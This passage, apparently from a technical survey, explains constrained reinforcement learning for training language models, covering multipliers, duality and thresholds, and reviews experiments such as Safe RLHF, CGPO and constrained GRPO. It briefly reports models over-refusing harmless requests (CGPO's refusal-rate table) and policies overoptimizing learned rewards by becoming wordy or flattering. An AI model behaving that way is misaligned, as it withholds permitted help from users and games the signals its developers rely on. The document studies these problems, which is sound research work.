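GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort a multiplier just as it distorts a fixed weight. Girgis and colleagues saw this when they trained a driving model. When they added the rewards before standardizing, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the policy still missed its target. The multipliers had a maximum because the researchers used a softmax, which keeps all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. They also scored each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so every threshold was a rate, such as violations in at most 1% of cases.

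### A threshold for the three programs

In the running example, A, B and C have scores (v, p) of (1.0, 0.2), (0.2, 1.0) and (0.55, 0.55). Suppose the developer requires an average v of at least 0.5. With a multiplier λ, the three rewards are

A: 0.2 + λ  B: 1 + 0.2λ  C: 0.55 + 0.55λ

B has the highest reward when λ is below 1, and A does when it is above 1. When λ is 1, A and B tie at 1.2 and C has 1.1. The best policy writes A 37.5% of the time and B 62.5% of the time, which gives an average v of exactly 0.5 and an average p of 0.70.

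Always writing C would also meet the threshold, but its average p is only 0.55, so it scores lower in the constrained problem than a policy under which most responses pass only 4 of their 20 tests. With the same threshold, C was the best single response under the epsilon-constraint method because B didn't qualify.

The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the average p falls as the threshold c rises. Raising c from 0.50 to 0.51 requires writing A 1.25 percentage points more often, which lowers the average p by 0.01. The drop in p divided by the increase in c is 1, the value of λ.

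### Zero duality gap

The constrained problem fixes a policy first and then finds the worst multiplier for it. Training in effect reverses this order by finding the best policy for each multiplier. Let d(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches for a given λ. d(λ) can't be lower than the true optimum, because any policy that meets the threshold has an L at least as high as its average p. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest d(λ) and the true optimum.

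In the example, d(λ) is 1 − 0.3λ up to λ = 1 and 0.2 + 0.5λ after that. Its lowest value, at λ = 1, is 0.70. This equals the optimum, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds generally if the rewards are bounded and if some policy strictly exceeds every threshold (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because the average rewards are not concave functions of the policy.

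In the proof, the best average p is a concave function of the threshold c because the attainable averages form a convex set. By a standard theorem, this concavity rules out a gap. In the example, the function is the straight line 1.2 − c for thresholds from 0.2 to 1.

Randomization is essential here too. If the policy had to give a single fixed response, the best p at c = 0.5 would be C's 0.55, but the lowest d(λ) would still be 0.70, leaving a gap of 0.15. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small for neural networks that can closely approximate any policy, but this is hard to verify for a language model of a given size.

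The theorem concerns the optimal value and doesn't identify which policy to use. A multiplier of 1 is the same as a weight of a = 0.5, where A, B and all their mixtures tie, so training with the multiplier fixed at 1 could end with any of them. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing the right multiplier is enough.

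Thresholds on averages don't give access to new trade-offs either. Paternain and colleagues point out that thresholds and weights trace the same Pareto front.

A threshold can still express a preference that no single reward can. With c = 0.5, the developer prefers always writing A to always writing B, because B misses the threshold, and prefers the best mixture to both. But under any fixed reward, a mixture's average reward lies between A's and B's, so it can't be higher than both. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses constrained problems as a challenge to the idea that maximizing one reward can express any goal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward can't express a class of goals that includes constrained problems. A multiplier that keeps changing avoids this limit, but the changes cause another problem.

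### The monitoring task

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an agent that moves between three places. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, which gives each place a third of the time.

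The weighted reward is 1 for a step in R₀, λ₁ for a step in R₁ and λ₂ for a step in R₂. There are four main cases:

| Multipliers | Best behavior |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ as often as possible, which is half the time |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ forever |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ forever |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, because every step earns 1 |

The first three kinds of behavior don't solve the task. The paper's claim that no linear combination of the rewards can induce the optimal policy is slightly too strong. When both multipliers are 1, the optimal policy maximizes the weighted reward, but so does every other policy, so training on that reward doesn't favor the optimal one.

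The multiplier update doesn't settle on a solution either, as the three programs show. Suppose η = 0.1 and the policy always adopts the best response for the current λ. When λ is below 1, the policy writes B, which misses the threshold by 0.3, so λ rises by 0.03. When λ is above 1, it writes A, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so λ falls by 0.05. Starting from λ = 0.985, the policy writes B, A, B, B, A, B, A, B, which returns λ to 0.985, and the cycle repeats.

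Three of these eight policies write A and five write B, so the average over training is exactly the optimal mixture of 37.5% A and 62.5% B. But a developer who stops training at any point gets a policy that writes only A or only B.

Real training adds a delay, because a policy needs many updates to change its behavior. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs, λ₁ rose above 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising during this delay, which made the swings larger.

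They fix this by giving the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. During training, the policy learns the best behavior for every combination of multipliers. After training, the multipliers continue to update while the agent works. If the agent has spent too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises until the policy sends it there, so the multipliers record past shortfalls. The researchers prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet every threshold with probability 1. The objective comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible distance between a reward and its threshold. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

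For a language model, this design would need a checker that works on users' prompts after deployment. It would also give some users A and others B, so it would meet the threshold only across users as a whole.

Another option is to save the policies from training and pick one at random for each use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store them all. Averaging their parameters isn't a substitute, because a network with averaged parameters doesn't generally behave like a random choice between the originals.

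### Getting the last policy right

A KL penalty removes the ties, as it does with fixed weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) adds one to the constrained problem, which then has a single solution. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probabilities and β = 0.1. The right multiplier is then about 0.93, and the policy writes A 31%, B 54% and C 15% of the time. Its average v is 0.5 and its average p is 0.68, slightly less than the 0.70 possible without the penalty. With the penalty, training on this multiplier as a fixed weight would give the right policy.

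With a weak penalty, the target range for λ is again very small. At β = 0.001, λ has to be within about 0.002 of 1, and the steps of 0.03 and 0.05 in the earlier example would skip over that range.

Having a unique solution doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The simplest model of the problem has two numbers, x for the policy and y for the multiplier. One update raises x·y by changing x while the other lowers it by changing y:

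x ← x + α·y  y ← y − α·x

The solution is x = y = 0, but each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²), so the pair spirals outward. Li and colleagues use a matrix version of this example. Adding a penalty of βx²/2, which stands in for the KL penalty, changes the long-run factor to √(1 − αβ + α²). In this simplified model, the penalty stops the outward spiral only if the step size α is smaller than β, which keeps the factor below 1.

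Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy approaches the solution, not just the average over training. Ding and colleagues note that good averages can hide large swings and constraint violations. They proved last-iterate convergence for two methods. One regularizes both the policy and the multiplier, and the other makes "optimistic" updates that anticipate the next gradient. Li and colleagues extended the optimistic approach to language-model training with a KL penalty.

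In the experiments, the optimistic update changes the multiplier in proportion to twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the pass rate was 0.2 below its threshold at the last step and is 0.1 below it now, an ordinary update would raise the multiplier in proportion to 0.1. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 and leaves the multiplier unchanged, because the shortfall is already shrinking.

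Li and colleagues prove that the distance to the solution has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor with every step. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, Slater's condition and a reference model that gives every response some probability. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the averages are exact. For a neural network, the researchers prove only that the final policy ends up in a neighborhood of the solution.

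The size of that neighborhood depends on the approximation errors and on the smallest probability of any response. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a 50% probability, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the bound may be uninformative for a real language model. The researchers also chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable, in a two-response example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.05 and in their language-model runs. Their results show that optimistic updates tolerate large steps better, but smaller steps might have helped the ordinary method too.

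### Averages, probabilities and single responses

Even if training converged perfectly, the policy would still write B more than half the time, because the constraint limits only the average. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains models to be helpful while limiting harm, starts by requiring every response to be harmless. It then replaces that requirement with a limit on the average harm score, because guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses is too hard.

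*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint, some on averages, some on probabilities and some on every outcome. The table applies these three types to the example.

| Requirement | Best policy | Average p | Responses that pass at least half the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average v of at least 0.5 | 37.5% A, 62.5% B | 0.70 | 37.5% |
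| v of at least 0.5 in 90% of responses | 90% C, 10% B | 0.595 | 90% |
| v of at least 0.5 in every response | Always C | 0.55 | 100% |

With many prompts, a developer can also set a threshold for each prompt's average. A policy that passes 95% of the tests on easy prompts and 5% on hard ones averages 50% if the two kinds are equally common, but it fails a per-prompt threshold of 50% on the hard ones. A per-prompt threshold doesn't protect individual users, though, because the policy can still mix A and B on the same prompt.

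For a 0/1 checker, the average and probabilistic constraints are the same, since the average of v is the probability of a correct answer. For a graded checker, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a suitable average constraint can imply a probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it. By Markov's inequality, an average v of at least 0.95 ensures that no more than 10% of responses have a v below 0.5. But in the example, the policy that meets this average constraint would write A almost 94% of the time and average only 0.25 on p, compared with 0.595 for the policy in the table.

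If each response gets one final score, the developer can instead define a new verified reward u that is 1 if v is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, then require an average u of at least 0.9. The rewards p + λu are 0.2 + λ for A, 1 for B and 0.55 + λ for C. C now always has a higher reward than A, and it has a higher reward than B when λ is above 0.45. The multiplier method works as before, but the policy now mixes C and B.

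Tasks with many steps are harder to complete safely. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that a high average probability of being safe is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout a task. An agent with an independent 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps avoids errors at 99% of steps on average, but completes the whole task without an error only 37% of the time.

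In another example, from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can repeatedly collect one unit of reward, taking one unit of damage each time, until it chooses to stop. If the damage may never exceed 5, the best policy collects five times and stops. If only the average damage has to be at most 5, the best policy without memory collects with probability 5/6 at each step and otherwise stops. Both policies average 5 units of reward, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage about a third of the time.

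Peng, Guo and colleagues call the underlying problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Suppose a response is safe if its cost is at most 0, and a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a constraint on average cost even though its second response is unsafe. They also tested a model that met this constraint although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training with the constraint didn't make it safer.

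Their method penalizes only violations, so a very safe response can't make up for an unsafe one. In terms of the example, the reward is

R = p − λ·max(0, 0.5 − v)

A gets 0.2, C gets 0.55 and B gets 1 − 0.3λ, so C scores highest for any λ above 1.5. The penalty no longer needs an exact value, and the swings between A and B disappear.

The average violation can't be negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly. Slater's condition therefore fails, the zero-gap theorem doesn't apply, and the penalty λ is not an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. Peng, Guo and colleagues instead raise λ as long as violations continue, up to a fixed maximum. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, 96.1% of responses met the safety limit, compared with 90.6% for a model trained with *Safe RLHF*.

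A language model that gives every possible response some probability cannot meet such a constraint exactly, so a developer who needs certainty about each response has to check it before the user sees it.

A trained model may also not meet its threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* doesn't formally guarantee that it will, and proposes a method that does so with a stated level of confidence. If 96 of 100 sampled answers are correct, the true rate could still be as low as 91% at the usual 95% confidence level. But high confidence that the average meets its threshold doesn't limit how many individual responses fail.

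### Thresholds out of reach

If no policy can meet the threshold, the multiplier never stops rising. Suppose the best possible policy passes 60% of its tests and the developer requires 95%. With η = 0.1, each update adds at least 0.035 to λ. After 1,000 updates, λ is at least 35, and the verified reward has at least 97% of the total weight. The learned reward then has almost no effect on training, and the policy still misses the threshold.

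Unreliable checkers can create this situation even when the policy is good. The best rule set on HardVerify-Math rejected 31.6% of correct answers, so a policy that answered everything correctly would have an average verified reward of about 0.68 and could not meet a threshold of 0.95.

Thresholds that are only just attainable can also require a large multiplier. Suppose some policy exceeds the threshold by a margin ξ and has an average learned reward p̄, while the best policy that meets the threshold averages p\*. At the optimal multiplier, no policy has an L above p\*, so p̄ + λξ can't exceed p\*. This gives the bound that Ding and colleagues use:

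λ ≤ (p\* − p̄) / ξ

In the example, always writing A exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so λ can be at most (0.70 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1, which is its actual value. If learned scores run from 0 to 1 and the largest possible margin over the threshold is 0.01, the bound could be as high as 100.

Developers can cap the multiplier to keep training stable, but the cap has to be high enough. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that constrained training is equivalent to training against the worst multiplier in a limited set, provided Slater's condition holds and the set contains an optimal multiplier. With a cap of 0.8, the policy in the example would always write B and never meet the threshold.

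### Who chooses the threshold

The algorithm finds the weight, but a person still has to choose the limit c. In *Safe RLHF*, developers adjust this limit to control how often the model produces harmful responses. This control is indirect because the limit applies to an average harm score, which is not a probability of harm.

Thresholds are easier to interpret for verified rewards than for learned ones. "At least 95% correct" has a clear meaning, but "an average learned score of at least 3" depends on a scale with no natural zero. This is a reason to constrain the verified reward and maximize the learned one, as in the problem at the start of this section.

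A threshold can also become a target, because once the policy exceeds it, the multiplier falls and training can give up the surplus for more learned reward. If a model already answers 97% of questions correctly, a threshold of 95% lets training lower its accuracy by 2 percentage points. Girgis and colleagues observed this effect in a simple grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time. The violation rate rose toward the limit as the multipliers adjusted.

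Girgis and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with short responses as the main objective and correctness as a constraint. They say they used the threshold to stop the policy from giving up accuracy for shorter answers, not because correctness matters only up to that point. But the multiplier update is the same in either case. A developer who values further gains in correctness above the threshold has to raise it or also give correctness some weight in the objective.

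If training settles, the final multiplier can help the developer choose the threshold. A multiplier near 0 means that the threshold barely lowers the average learned reward, so the developer can probably make it stricter. A multiplier of 5 means that requiring one more percentage point of correct answers would lower the average learned reward by about 0.05.

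## Constrained RLHF in experiments

Two early papers on constrained RLHF appeared in October 2023. *Safe RLHF* limited how harmful a model's responses could be, and *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) limited how far training could push each reward. Later studies examined problems more like that of combining learned and verified rewards.

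### A limit on learned harm

*Safe RLHF*, by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University, begins by collecting separate human rankings of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators also labeled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

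The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses higher scores. If c₁ is the score of the more harmful response in a pair and c₂ the score of the other, the loss is

loss = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁·c₁) − log σ(s₂·c₂)

where s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, so the cost has a meaningful zero, which an ordinary learned reward lacks.

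The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. The average cost had to be at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the next two. The share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points more helpful than the original, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

The gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also brought new preference data and new reward and cost models. A comparison with fixed weights isolates its effect better. The researchers trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1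 and 2 gave more balanced results but improved the model less than the constrained method did.

In theory, some fixed weight should have done as well, because training included a KL penalty. Perhaps the right weight was one the researchers didn't try, such as 1.5 or 3. Training may also work better when the weight can change.

Differences in the KL penalty could explain some of the poor results at extreme weights. *Safe RLHF* divides its combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the penalty's relative strength constant as the multiplier λ changes. The formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such division. If the researchers ran it as written, the penalty at ν = 100 was about 50 times weaker, relative to the rewards, than in a constrained run with the same weight. At ν = 1 there was no difference, so this doesn't explain why the moderate weights fell short.

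The constrained method needed tuning too. Between the first and second rounds, the researchers changed the threshold, halved the multiplier's starting value and quadrupled its learning rate.

### Stopping each reward in time

A constraint can also cap a reward to prevent overoptimization. Moskovitz and colleagues train the policy to raise each reward to the score at which true quality peaks, which they call the proxy point, and no further.

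The researchers tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of a conversation. One reward, METEOR, compared the line's wording with the real next line. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human judgment, the researchers used an average of several other measures of text quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They also estimated the pair of scores at which quality was highest, which differed from the scores at which it peaked when each reward was used alone.

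The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. Because this constraint is an equality, the multiplier that weights a score can drop below zero if the score overshoots, and training then pushes the score back down. A sum with positive weights can't do this, and neither can an "at least" constraint.

This version and one with "at least" constraints both produced better text than PPO with fixed weights, on average over five runs. The researchers chose the fixed weights from 10 trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points, which made the comparison fairer than usual. The constrained version also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Moving its thresholds up or down by 10% made the final results worse, so it depended on accurate proxy points. A third version, which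 maximized the weighted sum while keeping each score below its cap, did less well. The researchers think this was because its training was less stable.

The method needs some access to true quality to find the proxy points. To reduce the computation required, Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds within a single, longer run, using occasional quality measurements to guide the changes. This worked well with two rewards, but the range of workable thresholds was small enough that the search may have started near a good answer.

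*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the same idea to an ordinary reward model as a baseline, estimating the proxy point several times and choosing the most conservative estimate. With a verified reward, a developer could measure accuracy on checkable prompts during training and cap the learned score where accuracy starts to fall. But this would miss overoptimization that doesn't reduce accuracy, such as a policy becoming wordy or flattering.

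### CGPO's judges

Meta's CGPO (constrained generative policy optimization) was an early method that combined reward models with program-based checks. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) states its goal as maximizing the average reward-model score while requiring every response to pass every check and the policy to stay within a KL limit.

The researchers wanted the checks because their reward model made mistakes that a simple program could catch. On one arithmetic problem, it gave a score of 4.75 to a solution that ended in 15 and 4.59 to one with the correct answer, −15. On a task to recognize perfect cubes, it scored a program with an error-filled lookup table higher than one that the researchers had labeled high quality. The second program is also wrong, because it takes a square root instead of a cube root and so rejects 27. People can also misjudge code by reading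 it, and a unit test would have caught the errors in both programs.

CGPO calls its checks judges. Some are programs that compare final answers with an answer key, run unit tests, or check whether a response follows formatting instructions of more than 30 kinds, such as a required number of paragraphs. Others are language models that look for unnecessary refusals, factual errors and unsafe content. A response fails if any judge for its task rejects it.

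The researchers offer three ways to train on the results:

- CRPG gives a passing response the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a baseline response, and gives a failing response 0. It then subtracts the batch average and updates the policy.
- CRRAFT discards failing responses and any that have moved too far from the reference model. It trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response that remains.
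- CODPO pairs the highest-scoring passing response with the lowest-scoring failing one and trains the policy to prefer the first.

None of CGPO's optimizers uses a Lagrange multiplier. "The Perfect Blend" describes CGPO as constrained optimization, but the reward in CRPG, one of these optimizers, is the product gate described earlier, with the judges' combined verdict as v. CRPG can therefore also discourage correct responses that have low learned scores.

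CGPO also gives each kind of task its own prompts, judges and settings. The five tasks are chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, user engagement, and harmful requests, and three reward models cover them. Mathematics and coding get more sampled responses and a looser KL limit, because their judges are precise and finding a correct answer takes more exploration. The algorithm then adds the updates from all the tasks using fixed weights, so each batch still involves a weighted sum even though the scoring of an individual response does not.

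The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 600 steps. The table compares the starting model with the models trained with PPO and the three versions of CGPO.

| Test | Before | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 44% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval (coding), no examples in prompt | 15% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples in prompt | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
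| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| Unsafe responses | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

PPO's coding score collapsed only when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, the same model solved 66% of the problems, so it could probably still program but had learned to present its code badly. CRPG without the judges collapsed in the same way after about 180 steps, which is good evidence that the judges prevented the collapse.

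The experiment is weaker evidence about how to combine the rewards, because the PPO baseline wasn't a weighted sum of learned and verified rewards. It used one reward model for every prompt and no judges. Adding the judges' verdicts to the reward might have prevented the collapse too. The three versions also differ from each other as much as from PPO, and CODPO did worse than PPO at chat.

The trained models also did not meet the stated constraint that every response pass. Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG's failure rate tends to zero under certain assumptions. CGPO had judges for both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals, but CRPG's rate of unsafe responses on the test prompts rose from 3% to 5%, while its unnecessary refusals fell from 16% to 4%.

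### Constrained GRPO on mathematics

Constrained GRPO, by Girgis and colleagues, uses learned multipliers, and a program checks all of its constraints. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The policy had to write short solutions while meeting thresholds for correctness, formatting and giving a valid integer. The formatting and integer thresholds were 99%. The correctness threshold was 75% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for 3 billion and 95% for 7 billion, because a smaller model might be unable to meet a stricter threshold.

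The baselines were GDPO, which standardizes each reward and uses fixed weights, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds multipliers to PPO. The table gives accuracy, then average length in tokens.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% / 297 | 77.0% / 330 | 76.8% / 127 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% / 347 | 64.2% / 753 | 89.1% / 328 |
| Constrained GRPO, rewards added first | 64.0% / 247 | 75.1% / 335 | 73.1% / 120 |
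| Constrained GRPO, rewards standardized first | 71.2% / 293 | 80.2% / 350 | 88.7% / 257 |

The largest gain over GDPO is at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy is 88.7%, compared with 76.8% for GDPO. But the solutions are also twice as long, so the two methods trade accuracy against length differently. GDPO's 7-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than its 3-billion one, which suggests that the length reward had too much influence. A smaller weight on length might have closed much of the gap. Girgis and colleagues don't state their weights for GDPO. They also don't report a version in which only correct answers earn the length reward, although GDPO's developers had already found that this improved accuracy.

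The result for the smallest model is better evidence for the method. There, constrained GRPO was 8.3 points more accurate than GDPO and its solutions were slightly shorter, so a different trade-off between accuracy and length can't explain the difference, although better-tuned weights might.

PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate at 7 billion parameters, with solutions 28% longer, but it did much worse on the two smaller models. The benefit of a multiplier therefore depends heavily on the training algorithm. It also depends on how that algorithm combines the rewards. Constrained GRPO was less accurate than GDPO on the two larger models when the researchers added the rewards before standardizing them.

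Girgis and colleagues report that the constrained models met every threshold on the training set, but they fell short on correctness on the test set. The better version of constrained GRPO missed its correctness thresholds there by 3.8, 9.8 and 6.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest, which the researchers call a small shift. The version that added rewards first fell short by 21.9 points at 7 billion parameters. A developer who needs 95% accuracy in use would have to measure accuracy on separate problems and set the training threshold higher, if the model can reach it.

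### Constrained GRPO on the road

The driving experiment tested constraints against both weighted sums and a hard gate. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. Its overall score is a product:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (on the road) × (right direction) × (obeyed traffic lights) × quality

The first four terms are 0 or 1, and quality is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. One violation therefore reduces the whole score to zero. (The benchmark excuses violations that the human driver also made.)

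For constrained GRPO, the researchers maximized quality and required 99% compliance with each of the first three rules. They left out the traffic-light rule because the model almost always obeyed it. The weighted sums used either equal weights or an "informed" set that put 0.8 on staying on the road because the starting model was worst at that. In the table, GRPO standardizes each reward before adding them together. The last three columns show results for the real scenes.

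| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | On the road | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% | 90.8% | 0.954 |
| GRPO, informed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.890 |
| GRPO on the benchmark score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.944 |
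| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.721 |

Training directly on the benchmark score left that score worse than it was before training. Girgis and colleagues explain that a hard gate removes the learning signal whenever the model breaks a rule.

GRPO's standardization may have made the results worse by enlarging small differences in quality among plans that were all safe. This fits the results, since progress rose from 0.836 to 0.944 while collisions became more common. PPO, which doesn't standardize within groups, raised progress only to 0.862 when trained on the same gated score. But its overall score also fell, to 0.589, so the gate caused problems even without GRPO's standardization.

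These results are consistent with the success of gates in programming. The driving reward multiplied several gates together and gave no separate credit for passing them, so a safe but slow plan could earn little more than a dangerous one. The experiments didn't include a reward that adds a fixed bonus for safety, like the gated bonus v + v·p. Even the plain product did better than three of the four weighted sums on the real scenes, counting the two that added rewards before standardizing.

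Constrained GRPO had the advantage of adjusting its weights during training, which fixed weights can't copy exactly. It first raised the weight on staying on the road. At around step 2,500, when road compliance had improved but collisions had increased, it moved weight to avoiding collisions. Still, two sets of fixed weights are a small sample, and the researchers based the informed set on the starting model's behavior instead of searching for the best one. The constrained model also missed two of its 99% targets by several points on the test scenes.

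A constraint can be too strong as well as too weak. In the grid world described earlier, the agent had limits on both stepping on lava and running its battery low. When the algorithm added the rewards before standardizing, it drove both rates almost to zero even though the learned multipliers were small, and the agent reached the goal less often. Standardizing first let the agent do both at rates closer to the limits. Girgis and colleagues also warn that when several constraints compete, one impossible threshold can stall progress on all the others.

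### Changing the penalty or the constraint

Several newer methods keep the basic structure of *Safe RLHF* and replace one part of it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. For a limit d on the average cost, they maximize

average reward − λ·max(0, average cost − d)

The penalty applies only while the average exceeds the limit. (Unlike the rectified penalty described earlier, this one lets safe responses offset unsafe ones.)

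For programs A, B and C, if the average share of tests passed must be at least 0.5, the formula gives the objective average p − λ·max(0, 0.5 − average v). For any λ above 1, the single best policy is the mixture of 37.5% A and 62.5% B that solves the constrained problem. With an ordinary multiplier, that mixture could at best tie with other policies.

Pandit and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on knowing the right multiplier. The best policy that respects the limit pays no penalty. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective must therefore earn at least as much reward, and its penalty can't exceed its advantage in reward. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, this gives

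violation ≤ R_max / λ

To keep the violation below 0.01 with rewards from 0 to 1, λ would have to be 100. The paper's theorem allows rewards from −R_max to R_max, and for that range λ should be twice as large as the theorem states. In practice, the researchers used a moderate λ and didn't calculate R_max, so the guarantee may not cover the models they trained.

They also change the cost model. With k responses to a prompt, the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. Pandit and colleagues show that with five responses, the comparisons can already push a safe response into the unsafe range because the others are even safer. They also found that the older cost model was sensitive to words such as "dangerous". It rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous and unethical" to describe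 the method.

A classifier trained on safety labels alone agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. This conflicts with *Safe RLHF*, which had earlier reported that a safety classifier's scores were much less effective as the cost than its combined model. The two classifiers had different training data, so these results don't settle which design is better.

Human evaluators preferred the new method's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the method changes both the penalty and the cost model, so the win rate doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

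Two other methods change what the constraint requires. HC-RLHF, the high-confidence method from the previous section, limits the chance that training returns a policy whose average cost is too high. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). In its simplest form, RAD's dominance constraint requires the new policy to be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. Suppose the reference always has a cost of −2, and the new policy has a cost of −10 half the time and 5 otherwise. The new policy has the lower average, −2.5, but it fails the dominance test because its cost exceeds 0 half the time and the reference's never does.

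LARA, the method proposed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, trades off reward against cost while the model is generating a response, without changing the model's parameters. In principle, one can get the best policy under a KL penalty by multiplying the frozen model's probability for each response by exp((r − λc)/β), where r is the reward and c the cost, and rescaling. A developer could then change λ without retraining. For a verified reward, this would require either a checker that works on users' prompts or a learned model that predicts the checker's verdict.

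### How well the weights were tuned

A constrained method can beat a weighted sum simply because nobody found good weights for the sum. The effort spent searching for those weights varies a great deal between studies.

| Experiment | What the constraint measures | Fixed-weight comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Learned harm score | Seven weights |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Two automatic text scores | Best of 10 trial runs |
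| CGPO | Verdicts of programs and language models | None that included the verdicts |
| Constrained GRPO, mathematics | Correctness and format, checked by program | GDPO with unstated weights |
| Constrained GRPO, driving | Rule violations in a simulator | Two sets of weights, each added in two ways |

The best-tuned comparison used GPT-2 and a stand-in for human judgment, while the studies with newer models tried fewer weights. These results support the claim that a developer can reach a good trade-off with less searching by setting thresholds than by tuning weights. They don't rule out that a weighted sum could produce the same policy.

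Setting thresholds also requires searching. Moskovitz and colleagues needed 10 runs to find their thresholds, and Girgis and colleagues chose a different correctness threshold for each model size. The fairest test would give both methods the same number of trial runs and compare the learned reward at equal accuracy.

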